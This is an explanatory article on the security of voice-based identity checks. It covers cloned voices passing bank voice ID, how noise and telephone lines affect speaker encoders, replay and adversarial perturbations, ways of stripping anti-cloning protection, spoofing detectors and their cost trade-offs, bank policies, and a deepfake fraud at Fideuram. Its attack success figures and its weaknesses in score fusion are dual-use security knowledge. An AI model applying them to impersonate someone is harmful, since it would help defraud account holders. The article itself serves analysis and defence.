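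The BBC repeated the experiment with two British banks in 2024. Vahl's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* reports that a clone of her voice passed the checks at Santander and at Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds. She called from her registered phone number, which Santander's automated system recognised, so a criminal would probably have needed her unlocked phone as well as her voice. Passing the check did not in itself let her move money, but Vahl points out that it gave access to account details that can help a fraudster. She mentions a woman who trusted a caller posing as her bank because he knew about her transactions.

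These tests show that a clone can pass, but not how often. Each involved one person, and a journalist whose clone failed would have been less likely to publish the story. The bank app tested in China gives a better idea of the rate, though only for that app and 18 people.

Two British banks, Santander and Halifax, defended their voice ID systems. Santander told the BBC that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID, and that voice was one of several checks, which vary with the customer's request. Halifax called voice ID an "optional security measure" within a layered approach. HSBC has suspended its Voice ID system, according to Wang and colleagues.

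Santander and Halifax also said that voice ID is more secure than traditional checks based on what a customer knows, such as a password or date of birth. They may be right, since criminals can steal or guess these. None of these tests compared the two methods, and which is more secure probably depends on the customer. Someone whose voice is easy to find online is at greater risk from cloning than someone who has never been recorded in public.

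## How verifiers score noisy, replayed and manipulated recordings

A login recording is often of lower quality than the enrolment recordings because of street noise, a poor line or deliberate editing. Most such changes lower the true user's score and cause false rejects. Replay and small computed changes mainly risk false accepts, because a replayed recording of the user can score about as well as the user does, and the computed changes can lift an impostor's recording above the threshold.

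### Background noise and reverberation

The encoder takes as input the logarithm of the energy in each mel band, and noise changes that logarithm most where the speech is quiet. Suppose one band holds 100 units of speech energy, another holds 1, and noise adds 10 units to both. In base-10 logarithms, the loud band goes from 2 to 2.04 and the quiet band from 0 to 1.04. Noise therefore raises the quiet bands between the resonances of the voice, hiding some of what distinguishes one speaker from another.

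Researchers give noise levels as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal energy. At 5 dB, the speech has about three times as much energy as the noise, and at −5 dB about a third as much.

The most detailed figures for a GE2E encoder come from a Google paper, *Personalized Keyphrase Detection using Speaker and Environment Information* (Rikhye, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Its encoder was the same size as the 2017 network and was trained with the extended-set form of the loss. The team tested it on about 195,000 recordings from 1,241 speakers.

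| Background sound | Level | EER | EER with reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.65% | not reported |
| Noise without speech | 5 dB | 1.22% | 1.60% |
| Noise without speech | 0 dB | 2.04% | 2.90% |
| Noise without speech | −5 dB | 5.30% | 6.51% |
| Another person talking | 5 dB | 4.99% | 6.41% |
| Another person talking | 0 dB | 8.34% | 11.04% |
| Another person talking | −5 dB | 12.83% | 17.76% |

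A second voice degraded verification far more than cafe noise, traffic or music at the same level. It has its own pitch and resonances, so the embedding of the mixture may match neither person well.

These EERs don't show which kind of error increased, because each is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. In Rikhye and colleagues' test of a complete voice-command system, overlapping speech led the verifier to reject many true users. The system accepted a command only if both a speech recogniser and the verifier accepted it. With another voice in the background at 5 dB, the recogniser alone missed 23.6% of the users' commands, and adding the verifier raised this to 36.4%. In quiet conditions, the verifier caused no extra misses.

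They recovered this loss with a network that uses the enrolled user's embedding to suppress other voices before the verifier processes the audio. The network cut the EER under competing speech by about two thirds on average and reduced the share of missed commands at 5 dB to 22.8%. It made almost no difference with other noise, so for that they compared the signals from a device's several microphones, which reduced missed commands at 0 dB from 10.9% to 3.7%. A bank receives only one audio channel from a caller, so it can't make this comparison.

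Reverberation is speech reflected from walls, which arrives late and smears each sound into the frames after it. *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025), a study of searching audio collections for a given voice, found reverberation harder to handle than other noise and distortion because the reflections closely resemble speech. One public encoder, TitaNet-L, failed badly once the echoes took more than a quarter of a second to die away, even though its developers had included room effects in its training. In the study's office, the echoes took about half a second to die away.

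Newer encoders trained with other losses also lose much of their accuracy. In *SVeritas*, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025) added both noise and reverberation to crowdsourced recordings. ECAPA-TDNN's EER rose from 6.1% to between 16% and 25%, depending on the type of noise, and ReDimNet's rose from 4.7% to between 17% and 25%. In recordings of real meetings, these two encoders and two others had EERs of 12% to 22% with close microphones and 33% to 38% with distant ones.

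The same tests raised the EER of a WavLM encoder from 23% to about 40%. That is less than double, but a system that guesses has an EER of 50%, so the encoder had less accuracy to lose. *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (2026) allows for this by expressing the increase as a share of the distance to 50%:

$$D = \frac{\text{EER}_{\text{altered}} - \text{EER}_{\text{original}}}{50 - \text{EER}_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

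where the EERs are percentages. With a competing voice and reverberation, WavLM covered 65% of the distance to guessing and ReDimNet 44%.

Error rates also rise when voices overlap more. Across the 18 public encoders that Shangguan and colleagues tested, the average EER was 4.8% with light overlap and 17.6% with heavy overlap on one collection of meetings, and 14.8% and 30.0% on another. Their results also suggest that training data can matter more than network design. Of two encoders in the CAMPPlus family, the one trained on VoxCeleb2 had an EER of 6.5% on noisy and reverberant speech, while the one trained on a large collection of Chinese speech had an EER of 23.5%.

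Noise often comes with other difficulties, such as a caller who is upset. *InterBias-SV*, by Kamel and colleagues, tests whether the increases in EER from each condition alone add up when the conditions are combined. With emotional speech and noise together, the EER of encoders trained on speakers was on average 0.9 percentage points higher than adding the increases would predict. Individual cases ranged from 5.9 points below that prediction to 13.9 points above it, so a service can't rely on testing each condition separately.

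### Training with added noise

The usual remedy is to mix noise and room effects into copies of the training recordings. A GE2E batch can then contain versions of one speaker's voice under different conditions, and the loss pulls their embeddings towards the same centroid. This trains the encoder to rely on features that survive the noise.

In *Synth2Aug*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020) at Google used the softmax form of GE2E to train an encoder on audiobooks read by 2,218 people, then tested it on queries spoken into phones and laptops. Adding noise and reverberation to the training data lowered the EER by about a third, from 6.3% to 4.3%. Also adding synthetic voices as extra training speakers lowered it to 3.5%. The test recordings had fairly little background noise, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 18.4 dB. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from coping with unfamiliar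 microphones and rooms, and it doesn't show how much accuracy this training recovers in loud noise.

An encoder trained only on clean speech is sensitive even to mild noise. *Siamese x-vector reconstruction for domain adapted speaker recognition* (2020) tested such an encoder at signal-to-noise ratios of roughly 8 to 20 dB, and the EER rose by 55% in one scenario and 108% in another. Rikhye and colleagues trained their encoder with noise at ratios of 3 to 15 dB, but at −5 dB its EER was still more than eight times the clean figure. Some of that increase is unavoidable because loud noise hides part of the speech.

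The added noise and voices should also resemble those in the service's recordings. To verify speakers in classrooms, where many people talk at once, Tabatabaee, Liu and Espy-Wilson (2025), in *FT-Boosted SV*, further trained two existing encoders, x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN, on augmented recordings of children. This lowered both encoders' EERs.

### Telephone lines and compression

A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. If an encoder's 40 mel bands are spread evenly up to 8,000 Hz, only a little over half of them contain much speech from a phone call. A user who enrolled through a good microphone and then logs in by phone will usually get a lower score, because the two recordings differ in every frame.

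Enrolling by phone reduces the mismatch but does not restore the missing frequencies. In the x-vector study from 2020, the EER was 3.5% on recordings with 16,000 samples per second and 7% on the same recordings reduced to 8,000, even with an encoder made for the lower rate. Calling over the same kind of line as the user can also help an impostor, because the line may affect both of their embeddings in similar ways.

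Mobile networks and internet calls also compress speech with a codec, which discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. In a neural codec, one network reduces the speech to a compact code and a second generates new audio from that code. The output may sound like the caller but lack a feature that the speaker encoder uses, which would lower the score.

Evidence about conventional codecs is mixed. In *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations*, Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that all four modern encoders they tested became less accurate under mismatched conditions. Baali and colleagues list compression among the main weaknesses of current verifiers, but their published figures don't support this. ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 6.13% without compression and 6.15% with each of three codecs. For every encoder and type of noise,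 the three codecs gave identical results, which is implausible for such different methods, so the test software may have failed to compress the audio.

Kamel and colleagues warn of this fault in their own software, which can return the original audio when a codec fails. In their results, four Bluetooth codecs left the average EER unchanged at 24.6%. The codecs may be harmless, or some recordings may have gone through unaltered.

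Borodin and colleagues ran a more informative test with 26 kinds of degradation, which raised their best system's EER to about 2%. They pooled all the scores, so one threshold had to work for every version of the audio, as it does in a real service. On real recordings from different devices and channels, the 18 encoders in OpenSVBench did much worse, with an average EER between 15% and 18%.

### Changes of pitch and speed

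Playing a recording 10% faster multiplies every frequency in it by 1.1. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz rises to 132 Hz, and a vowel resonance at 500 Hz moves to 550 Hz. With 40 mel bands up to 8,000 Hz, that resonance moves about two thirds of the way to the next band, and one at 2,500 Hz moves by more than a band. The altered speech resembles that of a person with a shorter vocal tract, so the true user's score should fall.

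Software can also change the speed of speech while keeping its frequencies. The frames then contain much the same sounds, but the sounds follow one another at a different rate. Embeddings from the older encoders that Wang, Qian and Yu probed retained clear traces of whether someone had slowed the speech down or sped it up. Those results don't show how much the score against a voiceprint would change, or how a GE2E encoder would respond. According to *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness*, a verifier's resistance to "temporal degradation" depends on the form of its input, so a larger network may not help.

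An arbitrary change of pitch or speed mostly causes false rejects, because it is unlikely to make an impostor sound more like a particular user. A change aimed at that user could, although people are not very good at making one. In their survey of threats to voice authentication, Kamel and colleagues describe a study in which professional impersonators raised the false accept rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. In another study, researchers altered the resonances of an attacker's voice by physical means and succeeded in 60% of attempts against text-independent systems, but the attacker's natural pitch already had to be close to the target's. Voice conversion software does not require this similarity in pitch.

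### Replay of a genuine recording

An encoder trained only to judge identity is not trained to give replayed recordings low scores. The voice is the true user's, so the recording should be close to the user's voiceprint. Even a text-dependent system should accept a replay of the right phrase, because it checks only that the claimed person said that phrase.

Playing a recording through a loudspeaker in a room changes the audio, but developers train encoders to ignore such changes. Google's 2021 encoder still had an EER of only 1.60% on speech with added noise at 5 dB and reverberation. Training that helps a user log in from across the room therefore probably also helps a replayed recording pass verification.

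In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.41 accepted 92% of true users. If replaying a recording lowered each score by 0.05, the same threshold would accept 86% of the replays. A higher threshold would reject more replays, but it would also reject nearly as many live users.

A stolen enrolment recording could score higher than the live user. Suppose Anna enrolled with five recordings that have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, and a new live recording also has a cosine of 0.5 with each. The live recording scores 0.65 against her voiceprint, while an exact copy of one of the five scores 0.77 because that recording makes up a fifth of the voiceprint. The leave-one-out rule removes the same advantage during GE2E training. Operators who keep enrolment audio to update their encoders therefore have another reason to protect it.

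Replay is also the oldest known attack. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented case to the 1990s, when researchers got past early verifiers with a recorded voice sample. A fixed phrase protects a user only until someone records them saying it. If the service asks for new words each time, the attacker needs a recording that contains those words. Even then, the score can't be used to distinguish a replay from live speech, so the service needs a separate detector for that.

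### Small computed perturbations

Random noise usually moves an embedding away from the user's voiceprint, whereas an adversarial perturbation is calculated to move it in a chosen direction. The perturbation can make a verifier accept an impostor or reject the true user, even though the recording sounds almost the same to a listener.

In *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) tested the design that Heigold and colleagues had introduced, the direct predecessor of GE2E. They trained four versions, using two speech datasets and two kinds of acoustic features. Adversarial changes to the recordings raised the false accept rate from 1–11% to 70–95%. Overall accuracy fell from 82–88% to 10–38%, so the changes also caused many false rejects.

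Those results assume full access to the verifier. When Kreuk and colleagues calculated the changes on one model and tested them on another, trained on different speech with different features, the false accept rate rose from 12% to 46%. Listeners who had to match a recording to its altered or unaltered version were right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had rebuilt both versions from acoustic features, which may have masked some differences. The verifiers also performed poorly before the attack, which the researchers attribute to limited training data.

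Later studies reported similar success against stronger systems. The survey by Kamel and colleagues includes these results:

| Verifier | What the researchers could use | How the audio arrived | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-vector | The whole model | As a digital file | 98% |
| X-vector | The whole model | Through a loudspeaker | 50% |
| I-vector | The verifier's responses | Not stated | Over 90% |
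| Commercial services, including Microsoft Azure | No access to the target | Not stated | 89.3% |
| Not named | No access to the model's parameters | Through a loudspeaker | 85% |

The first two rows come from one study and show how much playback can weaken the effect. The success of another method depended heavily on the loudspeaker and the background noise. Some perturbations still work after playback, as the 85% in the last row shows. Different researchers used different speakers and measures, so the rows can't be used to rank the verifiers. None of these verifiers is known to use GE2E.

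These results also don't show whether a perturbation would survive a phone call, where the line removes some frequencies and a codec may discard small details. One of the two collections Kreuk and colleagues used consists of speech sent through a telephone network, but they made their changes after the speech had been transmitted.

In *SVeritas*, Baali and colleagues report EERs for perturbed recordings of 38% to 53% with one method and 11% to 62% with another, across five encoders. Each pair consisted of an altered and an unaltered recording of the same person, so the results show how altered speech compares with its own speaker, not how often an impostor would be accepted.

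Perturbations intended for other systems can also affect a verifier. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) tested a verifier on recordings altered to make a speech recogniser produce the wrong words. When the intended false transcript was a very short command, the verifier still matched every recording to the right speaker. With some longer phrases, the match rate fell to between 85% and 99%.

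Developers can include perturbed recordings in training. This was the most effective defence in one study that Kamel and colleagues describe, but it made the system less accurate on ordinary recordings.

### Recordings altered to prevent cloning

Speakers can use the same idea to protect themselves from voice cloning. Before publishing a recording, they add a small perturbation intended to make cloning software copy the wrong voice. People should still recognise the speaker in the recording, but a clone made from it should not sound like that person or pass a verifier.

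*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three such methods still work when someone tries to remove the protection before cloning. The tests used six cloning systems and recordings of 25 audiobook readers. One of the two verifiers was Resemblyzer, with a threshold of 0.697, at which its EER on real speech was 1.6%. The table gives the share of clones that Resemblyzer accepted.

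| Protection method | Protection intact | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 16% | 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 83% |

All three methods worked well, but only against attackers who didn't try to remove the protection. The other verifier, ECAPA-TDNN, gave similar results, accepting 4% to 15% of clones before removal and 66% to 75% afterwards. In a listening test with 20 people, clones made after removal also sounded more like the real speakers. Fan and colleagues kept only the voices and cloning systems whose clones passed at least one verifier without protection, so the rates don't apply to cloning in general.

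The low rates with the protection intact are also somewhat optimistic. In most of the tests, the protection was designed with knowledge of the cloning system, which a person posting a video rarely has. Resemblyzer accepted 41% and 46% of the clones from two systems that AntiFake was not designed against, even with the protection intact. AttackVC and VoiceGuard did not work at all against one of the six systems, and their averages exclude that system.

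Fan and colleagues then let the protector account for the removal method in advance. In this test, which used one protection method and one cloning system, Resemblyzer still accepted more than 80% of the clones after removal. They warn that such protection may give people a false sense of security.

*SceneGuard* (2025) protects speech by adding audible background noise that suits the setting, such as airport sounds for a recording made in an airport. The speaker has to accept this noise in the published recording. The paper reports that the protection survived MP3 compression and became stronger after noise reduction or filtering. This doesn't conflict with the result from Fan and colleagues, who used a method designed to remove such protection rather than these common forms of processing.

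*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) reports a method of inaudible protection that is up to 45 times as fast as earlier ones, with better sound quality. Faster protection would make it easier to treat every recording before publication, but it can't help with recordings that are already online. An attacker can also save a protected recording and wait for better ways to remove the protection.

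## Detecting fake speech and adding other checks

To reject cloned or replayed speech, a service can run a second model on the same audio, add checks that do not depend on the audio, or do both.

### What a spoofing detector does

A spoofing detector estimates whether a recording is live human speech or a fake. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) write the detector's output as two probabilities that add up to 1, one for fake speech and one for real ("bona fide") speech. The detector does not use a voiceprint, so it needs no enrolment and gives the same answer whoever the caller claims to be.

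A fake-speech detector learns from recordings labelled "real" or "fake" instead of by speaker. A speaker encoder should give Anna's voice and a good clone of it similar embeddings, and give Ben's voice a different one. The detector should instead separate Anna's voice from the clone and treat Anna's and Ben's real voices alike.

The two models may also receive different input. Google's GE2E encoder takes the energy in 40 frequency bands for each frame, which leaves out much of the sound's fine structure. Many detectors start from the waveform. In a design that Kushnir and colleagues describe as common, a large network pretrained on speech, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, turns the waveform into features. A second network, AASIST, then treats stretches of time and ranges of frequency as points in a graph and learns which to compare. Kushnir and colleagues trained a detector of this kind on about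 ten public collections. They added noise, filters, codecs and changes of pitch and speed to the training recordings so that the detector would not mistake speech over a poor line for synthetic speech.

### Combining the detector with the verifier

The simplest arrangement runs the detector first and sends only the audio it classifies as real to the verifier. Because a caller has to pass both models, reversing their order would not change any decision. The table extends the earlier bell-curve example, with a verifier threshold of 0.41. It assumes that the two models' errors are independent and that the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags real speech.

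| System | True users refused | Ordinary impostors accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 8% | 0.1% | 81% |
| With a detector that errs 5% of the time | 13% | 0.1% | 4% |
| With a detector that errs 25% of the time | 31% | under 0.1% | 20% |

The better detector stops most of the clones but rejects about one more true user in 20. The worse one, which has roughly the error rate that Hong and colleagues measured on unfamiliar generators, lets through a fifth of the clones and rejects almost a third of the true users.

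A system can instead fuse the two scores into one and apply a single threshold. This lets a caller who narrowly fails one test make up for it on the other, which helps true users on poor lines but can also help clones. Suppose a clone has a cosine of 0.75 with the voiceprint and a 0.20 probability of being real, while a true user on a poor line has 0.42 and 0.50. The sums are 0.95 and 0.92, so any threshold on the sum that accepts the user also accepts the clone.

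Developers can also train a single model to verify speakers and detect fake speech, or train two models together so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) is an example of joint training. Some evidence suggests that joint training helps. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier method that optimised a verifier and a detector together reduced their combined cost by 20% compared with training them one after the other.

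A separate detector is easier to update, however. When a new speech generator appears, the operator can retrain the detector and keep the existing voiceprints. If one network both produces the voiceprints and detects fakes, retraining it means recomputing every voiceprint.

### Counting impostors and fakes together

A service that faces both human impostors and synthetic speech has three error rates to weigh. The first widely used cost function for this, introduced in *t-DCF* (2018), assumes a separate detector and verifier working in tandem. It therefore cannot score a system that produces only one number. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed an "architecture-agnostic" version that needs only the final decisions:

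$$\text{a-DCF}(\tau) = C_{miss}\,\pi_{tar}\,P_{miss}(\tau) + C_{non}\,\pi_{non}\,P_{non}(\tau) + C_{spf}\,\pi_{spf}\,P_{spf}(\tau)$$

$\tau$ is the threshold. The three terms cover refusing true users, accepting ordinary impostors and accepting spoofed recordings. In each term, $C$ is the cost of one error, $\pi$ is the share of attempts of that kind, and $P$ is the error rate. Without the last term, this is the ordinary detection cost function.

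Suppose 90% of attempts come from true users, 5% from ordinary impostors and 5% from clones, and that accepting either kind of fraudster costs ten times as much as refusing a user. For the verifier alone, the cost is

$$0.9 \times 0.08 + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.81 \approx 0.48$$

The clones account for 0.405 of this cost. Researchers usually divide the total by the cost of refusing everybody or of accepting everybody, whichever is lower. Here refusing everybody has the lower cost, 0.9, so the normalised cost is 0.53. The detector that errs 5% of the time reduces it to 0.15, and the one that errs 25% of the time reduces it to 0.42.

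Whether the better detector is worth adding depends on how common clones are, because the clones it stops must do more harm than the extra refusals of true users. ABA Banking Journal (2026), an American trade magazine, reports that in data from 2024 roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. If clones were that frequent, accepting one would have to do about 45 times as much harm as refusing a true user for the detector to be worth adding. That is plausible for a bank transfer but less so for a balance enquiry. At that rate, only about 2.5% of the calls the detector flagged would be fakes.

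The same costs also lead to a better way of fusing the scores. Let $L_v$ be the calibrated log-likelihood ratio for "the claimed speaker" against "someone else", and $L_d$ the one for "real" against "fake". If clones score about as well as true users on the verifier, the cheapest rule is to accept a caller when

$$\beta_{non}\,e^{-L_v} + \beta_{spf}\,e^{-L_d} < 1$$

where each $\beta$ is the cost times the share of that kind of fraud, divided by the same product for true users. In the example, both are about 0.56. A true user with 2 on both ratios gets 0.15 and passes. A clone with 8 for the voice and −2 for being real has a higher sum, 6 against 4, but it gets 4.1 and fails. Under this rule, no voice score can be high enough to outweigh strong evidence of a fake.

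*Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) proposes training a system to minimise the a-DCF. Error counts are awkward to train on because a tiny change in a score usually changes no decision, so the training needs a smooth substitute for the count.

*SpoofCeleb* (2024), a collection of real and synthetic speech "in the wild", shows that a system trained to reject both other speakers and fakes can do much worse than a conventional verifier if it is trained on the wrong recordings. The conventional verifier was good at rejecting other people but not fakes, and its a-DCF was above 0.49. The combined system scored 0.9998 on the evaluation recordings when trained on different data, which is no better than ignoring the audio. When trained on SpoofCeleb's own data, it scored 0.2902.

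### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

The ASVspoof challenges are the main public competitions for detecting fake speech. The organisers give every team the same training recordings, then test the systems on attacks that those recordings don't include. The latest edition, described in *ASVspoof 5* (2024), has one track for detectors alone and another for systems that both verify the speaker and reject fakes.

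The speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from the English part of a large audiobook collection, and volunteers supplied the synthetic versions. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), by one of the competing teams, reports 400 speakers in the training set and 785 in the development set, which teams use to tune their systems. The fake speech in the training set comes from eight text-to-speech systems. The development set uses five other text-to-speech systems and three voice conversion systems, and the evaluation set has sixteen attacks. For the first time, some of these attacks include adversarial perturbations, and the organisers looked for attacks that could get past both detectors and verifiers. They also ran real and fake recordings through codecs, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognising compressed audio.

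The detection track of ASVspoof 5 uses the EER, a detection cost and a measure of calibration. The combined track uses the a-DCF as its main measure. Unlike the 2021 edition, ASVspoof 5 has no separate task for recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, so a good result does not show that a system would stop a replay.

Kushnir and colleagues report that, across the ASVspoof challenges and a similar Chinese series, systems usually do notably worse on the evaluation set than on the data used to tune them, because the evaluation set contains new generators and new kinds of distortion. A voice authentication service faces the same problem whenever somebody releases a better speech synthesiser.

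### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Hong and colleagues' detector is a severe example of this problem, as it became far less accurate on speech from newer generators. Hu and colleagues found another example in "hybrid" recordings, which join real and synthetic speech in one clip. The real part may mislead a detector that gives a single result for the whole recording.

Hu and colleagues recorded 12 people, cloned their voices, and made hybrids with real speech before, after or on both sides of a synthetic stretch. When detectors trained on other material were tested on the hybrids, their accuracy fell sharply. Fine-tuning on ordinary fakes helped, but the detectors still did poorly on unfamiliar mixtures. After training on the new dataset, the best type of detector was right more than 97% of the time. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the test used only a fifth of the speakers,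 which means two or three voices, and the test fakes came largely from the same production process as the training fakes.

Kushnir and colleagues tried to replace such spot checks with a guarantee. They draw many samples from a generator, run the detector on each, and use the spread of its outputs to calculate an upper limit on how often it will mistake that generator's speech for real. If $Z$ is the probability of "real" that the detector gives to a synthetic clip, then for any positive $t$

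$$P(Z > \tfrac{1}{2}) \le E\left[e^{tZ}\right] e^{-t/2}$$

where $E$ is the average over clips. Suppose the detector gives 0.1 to 99% of the clips and 0.6 to the rest, so that it is wrong 1% of the time. The lowest limit, at a $t$ of about 12, is then 4.1%. The full method adds a further margin because it has only a sample of clips. The limit is cautious, but a developer can calculate it for a generator that the detector never trained on, without knowing how either works. The tester still needs samples from that generator, so the guarantee does not extend to one that nobody has released yet.

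Kamel and colleagues conclude in their survey of threats that attackers can also get past a detector by adapting their attacks to it.

### Checks outside the audio

Asking the caller to say random words is the check closest to the verifier itself. It makes replaying a recording harder but protects much less against text-to-speech, which can produce any sentence, although the caller has to generate it quickly. Several large services don't use this check. The Australian Taxation Office (*Voice authentication*) and Services Australia (*Create your voiceprint*) give callers the same fixed phrase, "In Australia, my voice identifies me". The US broker Schwab also uses a fixed phrase. Fidelity, another US broker, and Ulster Bank in the UK recognise customers from ordinary conversation, which makes an old recording awkward to use but does not test whether the speech is live.

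A service can also check where a call comes from. In 2019, Santander announced that UK customers could identify themselves by calling from a registered number and repeating a short phrase. Checking the number strengthened the voice check, but the two together replaced the personal ID and security numbers that customers used to key in. In *DRN 4784392*, a complaint to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, Santander explained that it had not verified a customer automatically because she rang from her mobile, while her telephone credentials were for her landline. She was the real customer, so the case is evidence that the check can inconvenience genuine customers, not that it stops fraud. A registered number also doesn't prove identity, because fraudsters can disguise the origin of a call.

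A call-back protects against faked caller numbers because the bank hangs up and rings the number it has on file, which does not reach a fraudster who has only faked that number. It does not help if the fraudster has the customer's phone or has persuaded the phone company to redirect calls. The case for call-backs is based more on this reasoning than on published fraud rates.

In principle, the strongest addition is a second factor, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, because a cloned voice doesn't help a fraudster obtain it. If 81% of clones pass the voice check and one fraudster in 100 also has the customer's phone, about 0.8% pass both checks. The US investment company Vanguard offers voice verification but lists security codes as a required form of multi-factor authentication. NIST's rules for US agencies don't allow voice as a biometric factor.

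Second factors exclude some people. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme rejected a complaint that requiring an app to approve internet banking actions discriminated against older customers (*Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers*, 2025). It noted that the rule applied to everyone and was part of an industry-wide move to more secure authentication.

Finally, a service can limit what a voice match unlocks. According to Services Australia's *Making it easier to call us*, a match opens the customer's record on the automated line and allows several transactions without speaking to an officer. NatWest is stricter about large sums. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5690207*, a customer who wanted to move more than £20,000 by phone had to send it in three parts over three days. The delay gives the customer and the bank time to notice a fraudster who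 has already got in, even one using a cloned voice that every other check missed.

### Who kept voice ID in 2025 and 2026

Many banks and public agencies still offer voice ID, and most give speed or convenience as a reason. The dates below are from the most recent evidence that each service was available.

| Provider | Still offered in | What the provider says for it |
|---|---|---|
| Santander UK | August 2025 | More secure, and no keypad needed |
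| Australian Taxation Office | January 2026 | Saves time, avoids security questions, secure |
| Services Australia | March 2026 | Quick and secure |
| Schwab | May 2026 | Among the fastest and most convenient ways to identify yourself |
| Fidelity | July 2026 | "A very strong level of security" |
| Ulster Bank | July 2026 | Easier, faster and secure, with no password |
| Vanguard | August 2026 | Safe, fast access |

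The entry for Santander comes from its *Telephone Banking*, which tells customers that Voice ID "lets your voice be your password". Halifax also uses voice recognition as one of several checks, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*. The customer in that case wanted to know why he could not use it. The ombudsman found that Halifax did not have to explain, and that the design of its security systems was mainly a matter for its own commercial judgement.

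HSBC went the other way and suspended its Voice ID, as Wang and colleagues reported in 2025.

Enrolment at the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) is optional, and callers without a voiceprint answer questions each time. But the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) states that in some cases the office creates voiceprints without relying on consent, to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. The office may also keep a deleted voiceprint in anonymised form for up to 18 months for fraud investigations. An agency can therefore use voiceprints to recognise repeat fraudsters as well as to verify customers.

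### The arguments over keeping it

The best-documented benefit is time saved. In 2018, Biometric Update's *Australian tax office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics* reported that the system had cut the average enquiry by 48 seconds, which comes to more than 13,000 hours over a million calls.

Providers also argue that voice ID is safer than passwords and security questions, as Australian Government Architecture does for the tax office's system. Security questions do have faults. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026), an older New Zealand customer failed her bank's four questions, lost access to online banking and said the experience made her feel like a scammer.

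Voice checks can also fail for genuine customers. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6199715* concerns a Santander customer with no mobile phone or online banking. Voice recognition had worked for her before, but it failed two days before the end of the tax year, when she wanted to move money into a tax-free savings account. Santander offered her £50.

Neither complaint shows which method lets in more fraudsters. Comparing the methods would require fraud rates for similar customers using each one, which the providers' public statements do not include. Santander reported no fraud resulting from voice ID, but a bank may not always discover how a fraudster got past its checks.

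The argument that other checks back up the voice check is stronger, because it doesn't require the voice check to be reliable on its own. After the Guardian's test of Centrelink in 2023, the head of Services Australia called voice recognition "highly secure" and said the agency applies extra tests if it sees unusual circumstances, according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*. But other checks only help if they still apply when the voice matches, and at several of these services the appeal of voice ID is that the customer can skip a PIN, a password or a set of questions.

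Some of the providers' other claims do not address voice cloning. Fidelity assures customers that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere", but an attacker can clone a voice from a recording without stealing the voiceprint. Schwab compares the voiceprint to a fingerprint, a comparison that Yang and colleagues reject in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*.

A voice check is indefensible as the only barrier to an account. The Chinese bank app that Wang and colleagues tested refused more than half of the cloned clips, but it accepted clones of most volunteers' voices within three attempts. The check may still be useful as one signal among several, because it stops nearly all impostors who use their own voices. Critics hold that the voice should no longer count as proof of identity. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "crazy" that some financial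 institutions still accept a voiceprint and said that "AI has fully defeated that", as quoted in Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). Given how many clips the bank app refused, that overstates the evidence for any single attempt.

Bankers seem to be moving towards this position. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that they acknowledge the threat from cloned voices and are working on stronger verification.

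Fraud statistics are of limited help because they seem to cover fraud against people as well as against speaker verification systems, and the two need different remedies. ABA Banking Journal reports that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025, and that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions had grown about twentyfold the year before. But its leading example is fraud against a person, a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer.

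### The Fideuram fraud

The largest recent case of this sort involved Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private banking arm. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that fraudsters stole €95 million. In February 2026, Fideuram's then chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller with the voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request.

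The sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), citing the newspaper Corriere della Sera, adds that Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised him. The account details came in emails that appeared to be from the law firm. The sum was large but not unusual for a bank that manages €450 billion.

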